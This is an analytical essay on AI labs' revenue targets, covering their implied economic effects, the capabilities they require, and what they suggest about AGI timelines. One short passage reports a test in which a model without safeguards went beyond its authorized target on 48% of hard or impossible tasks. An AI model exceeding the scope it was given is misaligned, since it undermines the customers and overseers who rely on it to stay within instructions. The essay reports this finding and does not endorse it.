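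The mismatch is larger for 2030. Goldman's analysts now forecast $586 billion of business revenue for Anthropic alone. If half of that comes from the United States and Anthropic captures 35% of the value it creates, US customers would gain about $540 billion after paying Anthropic. That is roughly two and a half times the total effect that Goldman's economists projected in 2023 for all generative AI in 2030. The two forecasts are unlikely to both be right, although different teams made them three years apart.

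### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic published its own economic model in September 2026 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Charles Jones and three coauthors. The paper gives three scenarios for the economy up to the start of 2030. It attaches no probabilities to them, so they are not Anthropic's forecast, but they help show what kind of economy would fit the company's revenue target.

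The model covers the United States and divides work into cognitive occupations, which AI affects, and all others. The gain in TFP is approximately

labor's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × saving per task

The saving is the fall in the logarithm of unit cost. In the middle scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. This gain is net of spending on AI, because the unit cost of automated work includes the capital that does the task.

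| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Reduction in unit cost | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP above path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP gain in 2025 dollars | $0.5 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $10.9 trillion |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

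GDP rises by more than TFP because AI leads to a lot of additional investment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than without AI, and owners of capital receive most of the extra income. Capital income is 18.9% higher and labor income only 1.4% higher. If investors could not expand the supply of capital as easily, GDP would rise by 6.4% instead of 8.3%, and the average wage would be 1.6% lower than without AI.

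Korinek and colleagues describe the modest scenario as only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and the substantial one as comparable to forecasts that banks and consultants made in 2023. They group a Penn Wharton estimate with those forecasts, but Arnon's Penn Wharton path, which implies a cumulative TFP gain of about 0.6% by 2030, is much closer to the modest scenario.

The targets are for 2028. The model's growth curves imply that by the middle of that year, TFP would be about 0.45% higher in the modest scenario, 1.2% in the substantial one and 4% in the extreme one. At a capture rate of 35%, the targets imply a gain of 0.7% for the two labs' customers and 1.1% once we include other sellers, which is close to the substantial scenario. The total for all sellers would be 0.6% at a capture rate of 50%, near the modest scenario, and 2.4% at a rate of 20%, about midway between substantial and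 extreme.

The share of labor that AI replaces gives a similar answer. About $200 billion of the labs' combined revenue would pay for work that AI does in place of people. With half of it in the United States and a relative price of 0.2, AI would replace $500 billion of American labor, or 2.6% of the wage bill. Including other sellers raises this to 4.3%. In the model, AI automates 1.3% of labor by mid-2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 10% in the extreme one. (The two comparisons start from the same revenue, so their agreement is not independent evidence.)

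However, AI is much more expensive in the model. In the modest scenario, automated work costs 74% as much as human work, including all the equipment and software it needs. At that price, American firms would spend about $190 billion in 2028 to automate just 1.3% of labor, so the labs could meet their targets even if AI had barely changed the economy.

So with mid-range assumptions, Anthropic and OpenAI are asking investors to believe in something like the substantial scenario. In that scenario, GDP grows 5.4% in the year before 2030, faster than in any year of the dot-com boom. Public expectations also imply large gains. When the model's developers surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% higher than it would be without AI.

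The model has serious gaps. As Nolan points out, it calculates what the economy could produce but leaves out whether anyone can buy it, so mass layoffs cannot reduce spending and lead to more layoffs. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists other criticisms from economists who reviewed the work. Some doubted that exposed occupations will shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario only a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show, or that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up research. Models of explosive growth, which the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas have criticized, depend heavily on that speedup.

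### Productivity and employment so far

Current data can't yet distinguish between these scenarios. They are constructed to start from the same point in mid-2026, and Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. At the starting point, AI affects 14% of tasks and does a tenth of the work in them, or 1.4% of all work. The estimate from revenue is similar, at about 1.3% of American work, assuming that half of the $175 billion market is in the United States, the same share of revenue replaces labor, and the relative price is 0.2.

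An effect that small is easy to miss in productivity statistics. American productivity has grown 1.8% a year over the last decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If all AI sellers together capture 35% of the value, meeting the targets would add around 0.4 points a year between mid-2026 and mid-2028. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. If they capture 20%, meeting the targets would add about 0.8 points a year, taking growth slightly above the 2.5% a year in an AI scenario that Axios describes. A few years of growth at that rate would be hard to miss.

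Employment studies published in 2026 find effects on young workers but little sign of wider job losses. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

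The Canadian result suggests that the other two could reflect a weak market for young workers rather than an effect of AI. Even if AI caused the whole American gap, few jobs would be involved. If young workers in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of all employees, a 19% gap would equal about 0.4% of employment. Arnon also found that employment in jobs AI could do entirely was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021, but those jobs are only about 1% of the total.

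These results are consistent with AI doing about 1% of American work, because firms can absorb that much by hiring fewer beginners or giving existing staff more to do. The targets would roughly triple that share within two years. If the labs meet them and studies in 2029 still find no effect beyond a gap for young workers, most of the revenue probably came from AI doing new work or helping employees, which would mean the substitution shares estimated from Anthropic's product mix were too high.

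### Are customers spending ahead of the returns?

Skeptics take the same data as a sign that firms are buying AI before they know whether it is worth the money. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Nolan that apart from coding agents, the labs still have no product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers. The share of American businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 points in August 2026, to 56.1%. Monthly spending per employee fell 9.7% among the heaviest 1% of spenders, though Ramp cautions that the sample is small and August may be unusual. If many customers are still experimenting, the rule that buyers gain at least what they pay does not yet hold, and some will cut their spending before 2028.

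The usual reply is that returns come late and statistics miss part of them. Firms took decades to reorganize around electricity, and the time employees now spend redesigning their work for AI counts as a cost, while the resulting know-how doesn't count as output. Official figures also measure quality improvements poorly, and Arnon leaves both these and new products out of his projections. Aghion and Bunel argue that a thirty-year lag like electricity's, counted from machine learning in the 1990s, would put AI's gains in the next few years. If the lag is counted from ChatGPT instead, the gains would come in the 2050s.

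Lags can explain why measured gains are small today, but not why customers would keep paying more in the meantime. A factory owner who bought a generator in 1900 was committed to it for years, but most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and can cut back the next month. Their large and growing bills are therefore fairly good evidence that they see a benefit now, at least in coding. Spending is weaker evidence of a benefit at companies that bought thousands of subscriptions and are waiting to find out whether employees get more done.

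## Working out what AI must be able to do by 2027 to 2030

Anthropic could take in $200 billion in a year from more than 800 million people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot, or from two million employers who each pay $100,000 a year for an agent that does several people's work. The chatbot already exists, but agents that capable mostly don't. We can estimate how good AI has to be by dividing the revenue target by a plausible price to get the number of customers, then asking what AI must do to be worth that price. Forecasters have also fitted a curve relating revenue to benchmark scores, which gives an estimate without assuming who the customers are.

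### Spending per worker

The calculation is a single division:

workers needed = revenue ÷ yearly spending per worker

The table assumes that a worker costs an employer $50 an hour, or about $100,000 a year. An employer who only breaks even on AI has little reason to buy it, so the fourth column gives the time AI must save if the lab captures 35% of the value.

| Yearly spending per worker | Workers needed for $200 billion | Hours saved to break even | Hours saved at a 35% capture rate | What AI probably has to do |
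|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | 833 million | 5 | 14 | Answer questions and draft text |
| $2,000 | 100 million | 40 | 114 | Save about two hours a week on documents, spreadsheets and research |
| $20,000 | 10 million | 400 | 1,140 | Complete projects lasting days while the worker directs and checks |
| $100,000 | 2 million | 2,000 | 5,700 | Work unsupervised for weeks, doing as much as nearly three people |

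If knowledge workers in rich countries cost an average of $80,000 each (a guess), their $20 trillion wage bill covers 250 million people. Anthropic would need to earn $2,000 for each of 100 million of them, or 40%, which is a large share for one company.

Ten million workers at $20,000 each would also meet the target, but the United States doesn't have that many programmers. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) puts the number of American software engineering jobs at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000. If employers spent $20,000 a year with Anthropic for each of those engineers, the total would be $34 billion, a sixth of the target. The rest would have to come from programmers abroad or from other occupations.

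In practice customers will spend very different amounts. Five million workers at $20,000 a year, 30 million at $2,000 and 165 million at $240 would also add up to $200 billion. Half of that revenue would come from 2.5% of the users, so the target depends largely on how many people have work for which AI is worth $20,000 a year.

### Spending per task

Agents that work alone don't need a worker beside them, so it makes more sense to divide by the price of a task. Epoch AI gives an example from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

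At that price, half of Anthropic's target would pay for about 400 million such projects a year, or 16 million to 135 million years of human work. If the world has 30 million developers, that is between half and more than four times all the programming they do in a year. So unless customers order enormous amounts of new software, agents have to do work that buyers will pay far more for per hour of human labor saved.

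We can also convert revenue into a number of agents. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a MirrorCode run that cost $2,600. An agent working continuously at that rate costs about $50,000 a year, so $200 billion would pay for four million of them. Their owners would need a steady supply of tasks long and clear enough to leave to a machine for weeks.

### Milestones, and what current models can do

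The years in this table are rough judgments about when the labs' plans would start to depend on each ability. OpenAI expects $105 billion in revenue in 2027, the two labs' targets for 2028 total about $350 billion, and OpenAI alone projects $350 billion for 2030.

| Year | Ability | Why the revenue needs it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Day-long software projects | Makes $20,000 a year worthwhile for many programmers | Met for well-specified projects |
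| 2028 | Week-long software projects | Lets one engineer direct several agents | Met about half the time when results are easy to check |
| 2028 | Reliable office work beyond coding | Brings in tens of millions of workers at $2,000 or more | Partly met |
| 2029–30 | Unsupervised tasks lasting weeks or months | Makes agents costing $50,000 or more worthwhile | Met only where an agent can test its own work |

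For software, the usual measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. This length indicates the task's difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter.

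AI time horizons on software tasks have grown faster than even well-informed forecasters expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, managed about five. Two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

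*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, models could finish tasks of about ten weeks in late 2027 and ten months by mid-2028.

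METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would shift the date of a milestone by only about four months.

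A week-long horizon would not be enough for a product to do a week of anyone's work. METR compares models with new hires or contractors who don't know the project, and its original tasks have clear success criteria and can be scored by a computer. If only half of attempts at a 40-hour task succeed, a buyer who spends more than 20 hours checking each result loses money even if the AI is free.

This is why the longest successes so far are on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents that completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on large software projects after one or two hours of human guidance. The agents write tests and revise the program until it passes, so they can usually recover from a bad early decision. The author estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on such tasks than on METR's suite,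 but two or three times shorter on ordinary internal tasks at AI companies. Time horizons were also much shorter at 90% reliability.

Office work often lacks such tests. In February 2026, Epoch's newsletter reported an attempt to hand over three of its author's own tasks to AI:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but with wrong results and missing features. The author gave even odds of success by late 2027.
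- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback it still had so many small errors that the author preferred to start again, and the even-odds date was late 2028 or early 2029.
- ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site but invented the footnotes. This takes a person about two hours, and the author gave even odds by mid-2028.

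Those dates now look somewhat late, at least for the website. The same article predicted that models would manage tasks lasting about a day by the end of 2026, and they now manage tasks lasting about a week. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also describes the model as the world's best at operating a computer.

Models' judgment seems to be improving more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are harder than most office work, so the results don't rule out $2,000 a year for an accountant or a paralegal. But high scores on office tasks have misled people before. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic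 job tasks, yet Epoch found that the economic effects remained muted.

Customers also need to trust that an agent will stay within its instructions during long unsupervised work. OpenAI tested what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a company leaving an agent alone for a month will want evidence from more than one test.

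### From benchmark scores to revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, take a statistical approach. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They find that the leading lab's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, so

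points needed = 15 × log₁₀(new revenue ÷ old revenue)

Anthropic's reported run rate in the summer was $65 billion. To triple that to $195 billion, a lab needs a gain of 15 × 0.477, or about 7 points on the index. Lifland and colleagues put the index at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year, so a gain of 7 points would take about half a year. The top score rose by about the same amount between January 2026, when it was 154, and August.

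If revenue keeps growing tenfold for every 15 points on the index, Anthropic needs only 6 more points to get from its more recent $81 billion run rate to $200 billion, which it would reach in spring 2027. The company's target is to get there around mid-2028, by which time the index would have risen about 25 points at its August pace. The target therefore makes sense only if progress slows sharply or each point brings in much less new revenue than before. If progress continues at the August pace, meeting the target on schedule would mean revenue grows tenfold every 64 points instead of every 15.

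If AI progress stays at a constant 15 points a year, this method gives the same result as simply assuming that revenue grows tenfold every year. It becomes useful when the pace of progress changes, for example because data center construction slows or AI starts to speed up AI research.

The pace may already have increased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside the company. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on a similar internal index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the later rate is between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

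At 29 points a year, revenue would triple in three months instead of six, but six months fits Anthropic's revenue data better. Its run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, from $9 billion to $81 billion, while a gain of 24 points over those months would have meant about fortyfold growth at the old exchange rate. Either the two indexes are not comparable or each point now raises revenue by less.

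The function leaves out other things that affect revenue. A lab that raised the share of its computing power serving customers from 40% to 60% could sell 50% more without improving its models. If competition forced it to accept lower margins, its revenue would fall even if its models were just as capable. Adoption also takes time, and the relationship between capability and revenue may not stay exponential. Lifland and colleagues partly allow for these factors by assuming that Anthropic's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year in August, down from tenfold earlier. At that rate, revenue triples in seven to eight months.

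Commenters on the AI Futures Project post raised similar objections. One argued that corporate pilot projects and vendor financing could keep revenue rising even if capability didn't improve. Another pointed out that competition could hold revenue down even as capability kept improving. Both are possible, so revenue alone is weak evidence of how capable a lab's models are.

### Using revenue to date the Automated Coder

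Lifland and colleagues built the function to forecast when AI will become an Automated Coder, meaning that the leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They guess how much revenue the lab will have at that point and use the function to convert that revenue into a capability level. They then use a larger model of computing power and research progress to estimate when AI will reach that level.

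Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic would have $1 trillion of annualized revenue when it had an Automated Coder. Starting from $65 billion, it would need about 18 more points. At the August pace of tenfold growth a year, that would take 14 months, until October 2027. Doubling the assumed revenue to $2 trillion would add less than four months. The growth rate matters more, since reaching $1 trillion would take 20 months if revenue grew fivefold a year. In the $1 trillion example, Anthropic would hit its 2028 target about 10 points before it had an Automated Coder.

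Revenue is one of three methods in the forecast. Another extrapolates METR's time horizons, and the one with the most weight extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the labs. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers currently work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives May 2028. The larger model, with each author's own adjustments, gives these dates:

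| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028.

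Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is some evidence for that date, but less than three independent forecasts would provide, because the same person chose the parameters for each method and all three methods use the same model of future AI progress to convert those parameters into dates.

The August forecasts may already be out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the probability of this was below 4%. All of them now think AI that can replace a lab's human researchers, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

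### Could existing models reach the targets by spreading?

Both methods so far assume that revenue growth comes from capability, but much of it could come from diffusion. Better models can sustain rapid revenue growth only while new capabilities keep starting new adoption curves. If adoption of frontier AI as a whole saturates, You and Bye expect growth to slow from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and finally to the 20% to 30% of mature technology companies.

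The best evidence that capability matters is the jump in revenue that followed the coding agents of late 2025. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, soon after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Ordinary diffusion is rarely that fast, and customers had been able to buy weaker coding tools for years. But most of the new revenue must have come from more customers using agents, or from existing customers using them more, so the jump doesn't cleanly separate the effect of capability from that of diffusion. You and Bye suggest large projects and office work outside coding as possible next thresholds.

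The AI Futures function fits the autumn of 2026 less well. If it applied to OpenAI, two months of progress at 15 points a year should have raised revenue by nearly half. Instead, OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, even though the company was selling a model that could do week-long tasks. Anthropic's run rate grew 14% in October, compared with a predicted 21%. Two months is too short to reject the function, but OpenAI's flat run rate shows that better models don't automatically bring in more money.

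Existing models could probably justify the $200 billion of spending in Anthropic's target if enough people used them well. A hundred million workers at $2,000 a year each would be enough, and at that price AI has to save each worker about two hours a week. It would do so if it cut the time by 20% on tasks that fill a quarter of a 40-hour week. Some controlled trials have found larger savings, but the results vary a lot. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study in which AI made participants 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, a time saving of 4% to 17%, though METR thought selection effects had biased the result downward.

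But they would have to start paying within about a year and a half, which is very fast for office technology. More than half of American businesses already pay for AI, so most of the growth there would have to come from heavier use. Use could grow quickly in software, where agents are easy to adopt, but probably not in occupations where firms must first reorganize their work.

Relying on diffusion is also riskier for one lab than for the whole industry. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. If Anthropic's models stopped improving, competitors could offer the same abilities well before mid-2028, and many customers would switch or demand lower prices. Total AI spending might keep growing without better models, but Anthropic would probably need them to collect $200 billion of it.

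## Comparing the targets with forecasts of when AGI arrives

If Anthropic needs better models to meet its target, the target might also help to date AGI. Several forecasters have tried something similar with past revenue, extending its growth until AI earns so much that it must be doing most of people's work. The calculation needs current revenue, a growth rate and a threshold:

years to threshold = ln(threshold ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

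Revenue of $100 billion reaches $20 trillion in 4.8 years if it triples every year, and in 7.6 years if it doubles. Errors in the $20 trillion threshold matter less than errors in the growth rate, because halving the threshold to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only about eight months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one.

### Extending the revenue trend

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) sets the threshold at the total pay for work that people could do remotely. Labor receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the same share worldwide would be $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because such jobs are less common in most countries.

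Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of NVIDIA, whose chips most AI companies use. If revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, or around 2032. But NVIDIA's annualized revenue had been rising by a constant $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil assumed something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. This gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

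That 30% has a large effect. NVIDIA's revenue was then about seven doublings short of the threshold. If each doubling takes one year, reaching the threshold takes seven years. If the first takes one year and each later doubling takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before, it takes 26 years.

The $20 trillion threshold also assumes a relative price of 1, meaning that AI sellers earn as much as the people their AI replaces. At a relative price of 0.2, AI could do all the world's remote work for $4 trillion.

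Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 version uses economic output instead of pay. AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion, roughly tripling every year, and Greenblatt assumed that half of it came from the United States. Multiplying that $10 billion by ten, to allow for value the companies don't capture, gives an effect of $100 billion a year on US GDP. An effect of 20% of GDP, or about $6 trillion, would require 60 times as much revenue. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach that level in a little under four years, in early or mid-2029. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 35% chance that revenue would keep growing at least that fast until 2030.

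We can rerun this calculation with the $105 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking in by August 2026. The table also includes lower multipliers, because Greenblatt considered 3 and 5 possible and a capture rate of 30% corresponds to a multiplier of 3.3. The last column applies each multiplier to the two labs' combined target of $350 billion.

| Multiplier from revenue to GDP | Effect on US GDP in August 2026 | Date of a 20% effect, if revenue triples yearly | Effect in 2028 if both labs meet their targets |
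|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | Late 2028 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.8% | Mid-2029 | 2.7% |
| 3.3 | 0.5% | Late 2029 | 1.8% |

The date has barely moved since 2025, because revenue has grown only a little faster than Greenblatt assumed. But a multiplier of ten now looks too high. It implies that AI already adds 1.6% to US GDP, more than twice what Acemoglu projects for a decade. Most of that gain would have come in 2026, since the labs' combined run rate was only $30 billion in January, and it would have nearly doubled normal productivity growth. No such jump is visible, partly because GDP leaves out many benefits to consumers.

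The highest revenue threshold anyone uses is the size of the whole world economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) projected revenue from $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. You and Bye later assumed that revenue triples each year from a higher base, which reaches the threshold about six years after August 2026, or about a year later than the first projection. They point out that on this trend it would take less than four years for the labs' revenue to equal one year's growth in the world economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the method some weight but notes that nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to AGI.

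### Larsen's argument for AGI by 2028

Thomas Larsen is a coauthor of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 Larsen set out the case for short timelines in three steps:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep doing so.
2. The leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
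3. AGI will therefore arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

AGI here means AI whose removal from a lab would slow AI research more than removing the lab's people would. Larsen trusted the revenue range more than the growth rate, which would probably fall at some point.

So far the growth rate has nearly held. Tenfold growth in 2026 would put Anthropic's run rate at about $90 billion in December, and it had reached $81 billion by the end of October. Anthropic is therefore about to reach the bottom of Larsen's range, apparently without AGI in this sense. Lifland and colleagues estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. By that estimate, removing the AIs would cut the pace by about 40%, while removing the human researchers would presumably stop most progress.

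Larsen justifies the top of the range by arguing that if one company earned nearly a tenth of world GDP, AI as a whole would probably account for at least half. Half seems too high. Anthropic has about a third of the generative AI market, so if it earned $10 trillion at that share, the whole market would be $30 trillion, or a quarter of the world economy. That is still more than the $20 trillion that knowledge workers in rich countries earn, and it is hard to see how AI could earn that much by 2028 without being able to do most of their work.

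### Is the argument circular?

Some critics object that Larsen assumes the conclusion. If Anthropic can reach $10 trillion only by building AGI, then any reason to expect $10 trillion is already a reason to expect AGI, and the revenue forecast adds nothing. One critic compared the argument to predicting from a puppy's recent growth that it will outgrow every known dog, then concluding that it must be a mutant.

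The usual reply is that we know puppies stop growing because we have seen many do so, whereas AI could in principle do everything people do in the economy. This explains why the trend might continue, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who expects AGI in 2045 will expect the trend to break.

The objection applies to future revenue, not revenue Anthropic has already earned. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 would probably not have predicted ninefold growth in ten months from a base of $9 billion, so that growth should shorten their timeline somewhat. A target is different because it is a forecast. If Anthropic chose $200 billion partly because it expects its models to improve quickly, the target and the company's optimism about AI are the same evidence, and a reader should count it only once.

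### Can revenue outgrow computing power?

Anthropic's computing power was on course to roughly triple each year, so tenfold annual revenue growth would also require revenue per unit of computing power to rise about 3.3-fold a year. Earlier revenue growth came partly from giving customers a larger share of the company's chips, and that share can't keep rising forever.

Early evidence went against this objection, as Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gross margin on serving models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May. Each dollar spent on serving customers therefore brought in over $3.33 in revenue, up from $1.61. The rental price of an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, also rose 50% between December and July, which suggests that demand for AI was growing faster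 than the supply of chips.

But margins can only rise so far. Doubling revenue per dollar of serving cost again would require a margin of 85%, and doubling it once more would require over 92%. Customers would have to accept those prices while competitors offered similar models. So tenfold growth probably can't last through 2028 unless the supply of computing power also grows faster. Anthropic's target doesn't have this problem, because if its computing power keeps tripling each year, its revenue can grow 1.7-fold a year even if revenue per unit of computing power falls by more than 40% a year.

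### How often growth like this continues

Fast-growing companies nearly always slow down before they reach this size. Epoch AI found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales within a decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Other companies, such as Moderna, reached $10 billion quickly but have never passed $40 billion. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, growing from $1 billion to $100 billion took Microsoft 28 years, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance 6.

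Revenue growth slows for whole industries too. Erdil gives the example of internet companies, whose combined revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. It doubled about ten times in that decade and, after adjusting for inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

These base rates are evidence against both the target and the trend. At the target's pace, Anthropic's revenue would grow from less than $5 billion in 2025 to about $116 billion in 2027. No company on either list has come close to growing that fast. But Anthropic has already broken the historical pattern, with around $50 billion in 2026, so the pattern is a poor guide to exactly when its growth will slow. It is better evidence that growth will slow at some point, perhaps abruptly.

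There are already signs of this. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) calculates that it was only about $71 billion on September 30. At that pace it would grow about 1.7-fold a year, almost exactly what the 2028 target requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and it did in October. Anthropic warns that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

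Extrapolating from a few months of revenue growth is especially unreliable. In July, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 85-fold a year and would reach the size of the world economy in early 2028 if the trend continued. Wiblin warned against taking this literally. On that trend, the run rate would have risen from $47 billion in May to $300 billion or more by the end of October, but the actual figure was about a quarter of that.

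### Large revenue without AGI

Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota more than $300 billion, so a company can pass the bottom of Larsen's range without AGI. But both companies built those sales over decades, and much of Walmart's revenue replaced sales at other shops. An AI company that reached the same size in a few years would have to create most of its market.

AI could also earn a lot while remaining much worse than people at some things. Wiblin describes a rule of thumb METR uses, that a model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Customers will pay for the tasks AI does reliably, but they may still need people for the others. A system that regularly fails at a third of the work isn't AGI by most definitions.

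A given amount of revenue therefore implies more capable AI if it arrives sooner. Slightly better versions of today's models might bring in $10 trillion a year after spreading through offices, hospitals and law firms for a decade or more. To bring in that much by 2029, AI would have to take over whole jobs with little help, because companies wouldn't have time to build specialized products and reorganize around them. The targets are far below $10 trillion, and the two labs could meet them with AI that does about one in twenty paid hours of knowledge work in rich countries.

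### The targets against the trend

Anthropic's target implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year, much slower than any of these extrapolations. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year from October's $81 billion, the run rate in mid-2028 would be $3.8 trillion, 19 times the target. Tripling every year would give about $500 billion, and even doubling every year would give $257 billion.

OpenAI's plans follow the same pattern. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in 2025, from roughly $6 billion to over $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The $280 billion it then projected for 2030 implied 1.8-fold growth a year.

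We can put the target's growth rate into Larsen's argument to see how much this changes:

| Anthropic's annualized revenue | Date at tenfold yearly growth | Date at the target's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | End of 2026 | Early 2027 |
| $1 trillion | End of 2027 | Mid-2031 |
| $10 trillion | End of 2028 | Late 2035 |

If revenue grows tenfold a year, Larsen's hundredfold range for revenue when AGI arrives spans only two years, but at the target's growth rate it spans more than eight. If AGI is equally likely to arrive during each doubling of revenue within that range, Anthropic would have a 15% chance of AGI by mid-2028, when its revenue would reach $200 billion, and a 50% chance by mid-2031. Larsen's range already leans toward early AGI, so these dates should probably be later.

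### Dates from outside forecasters

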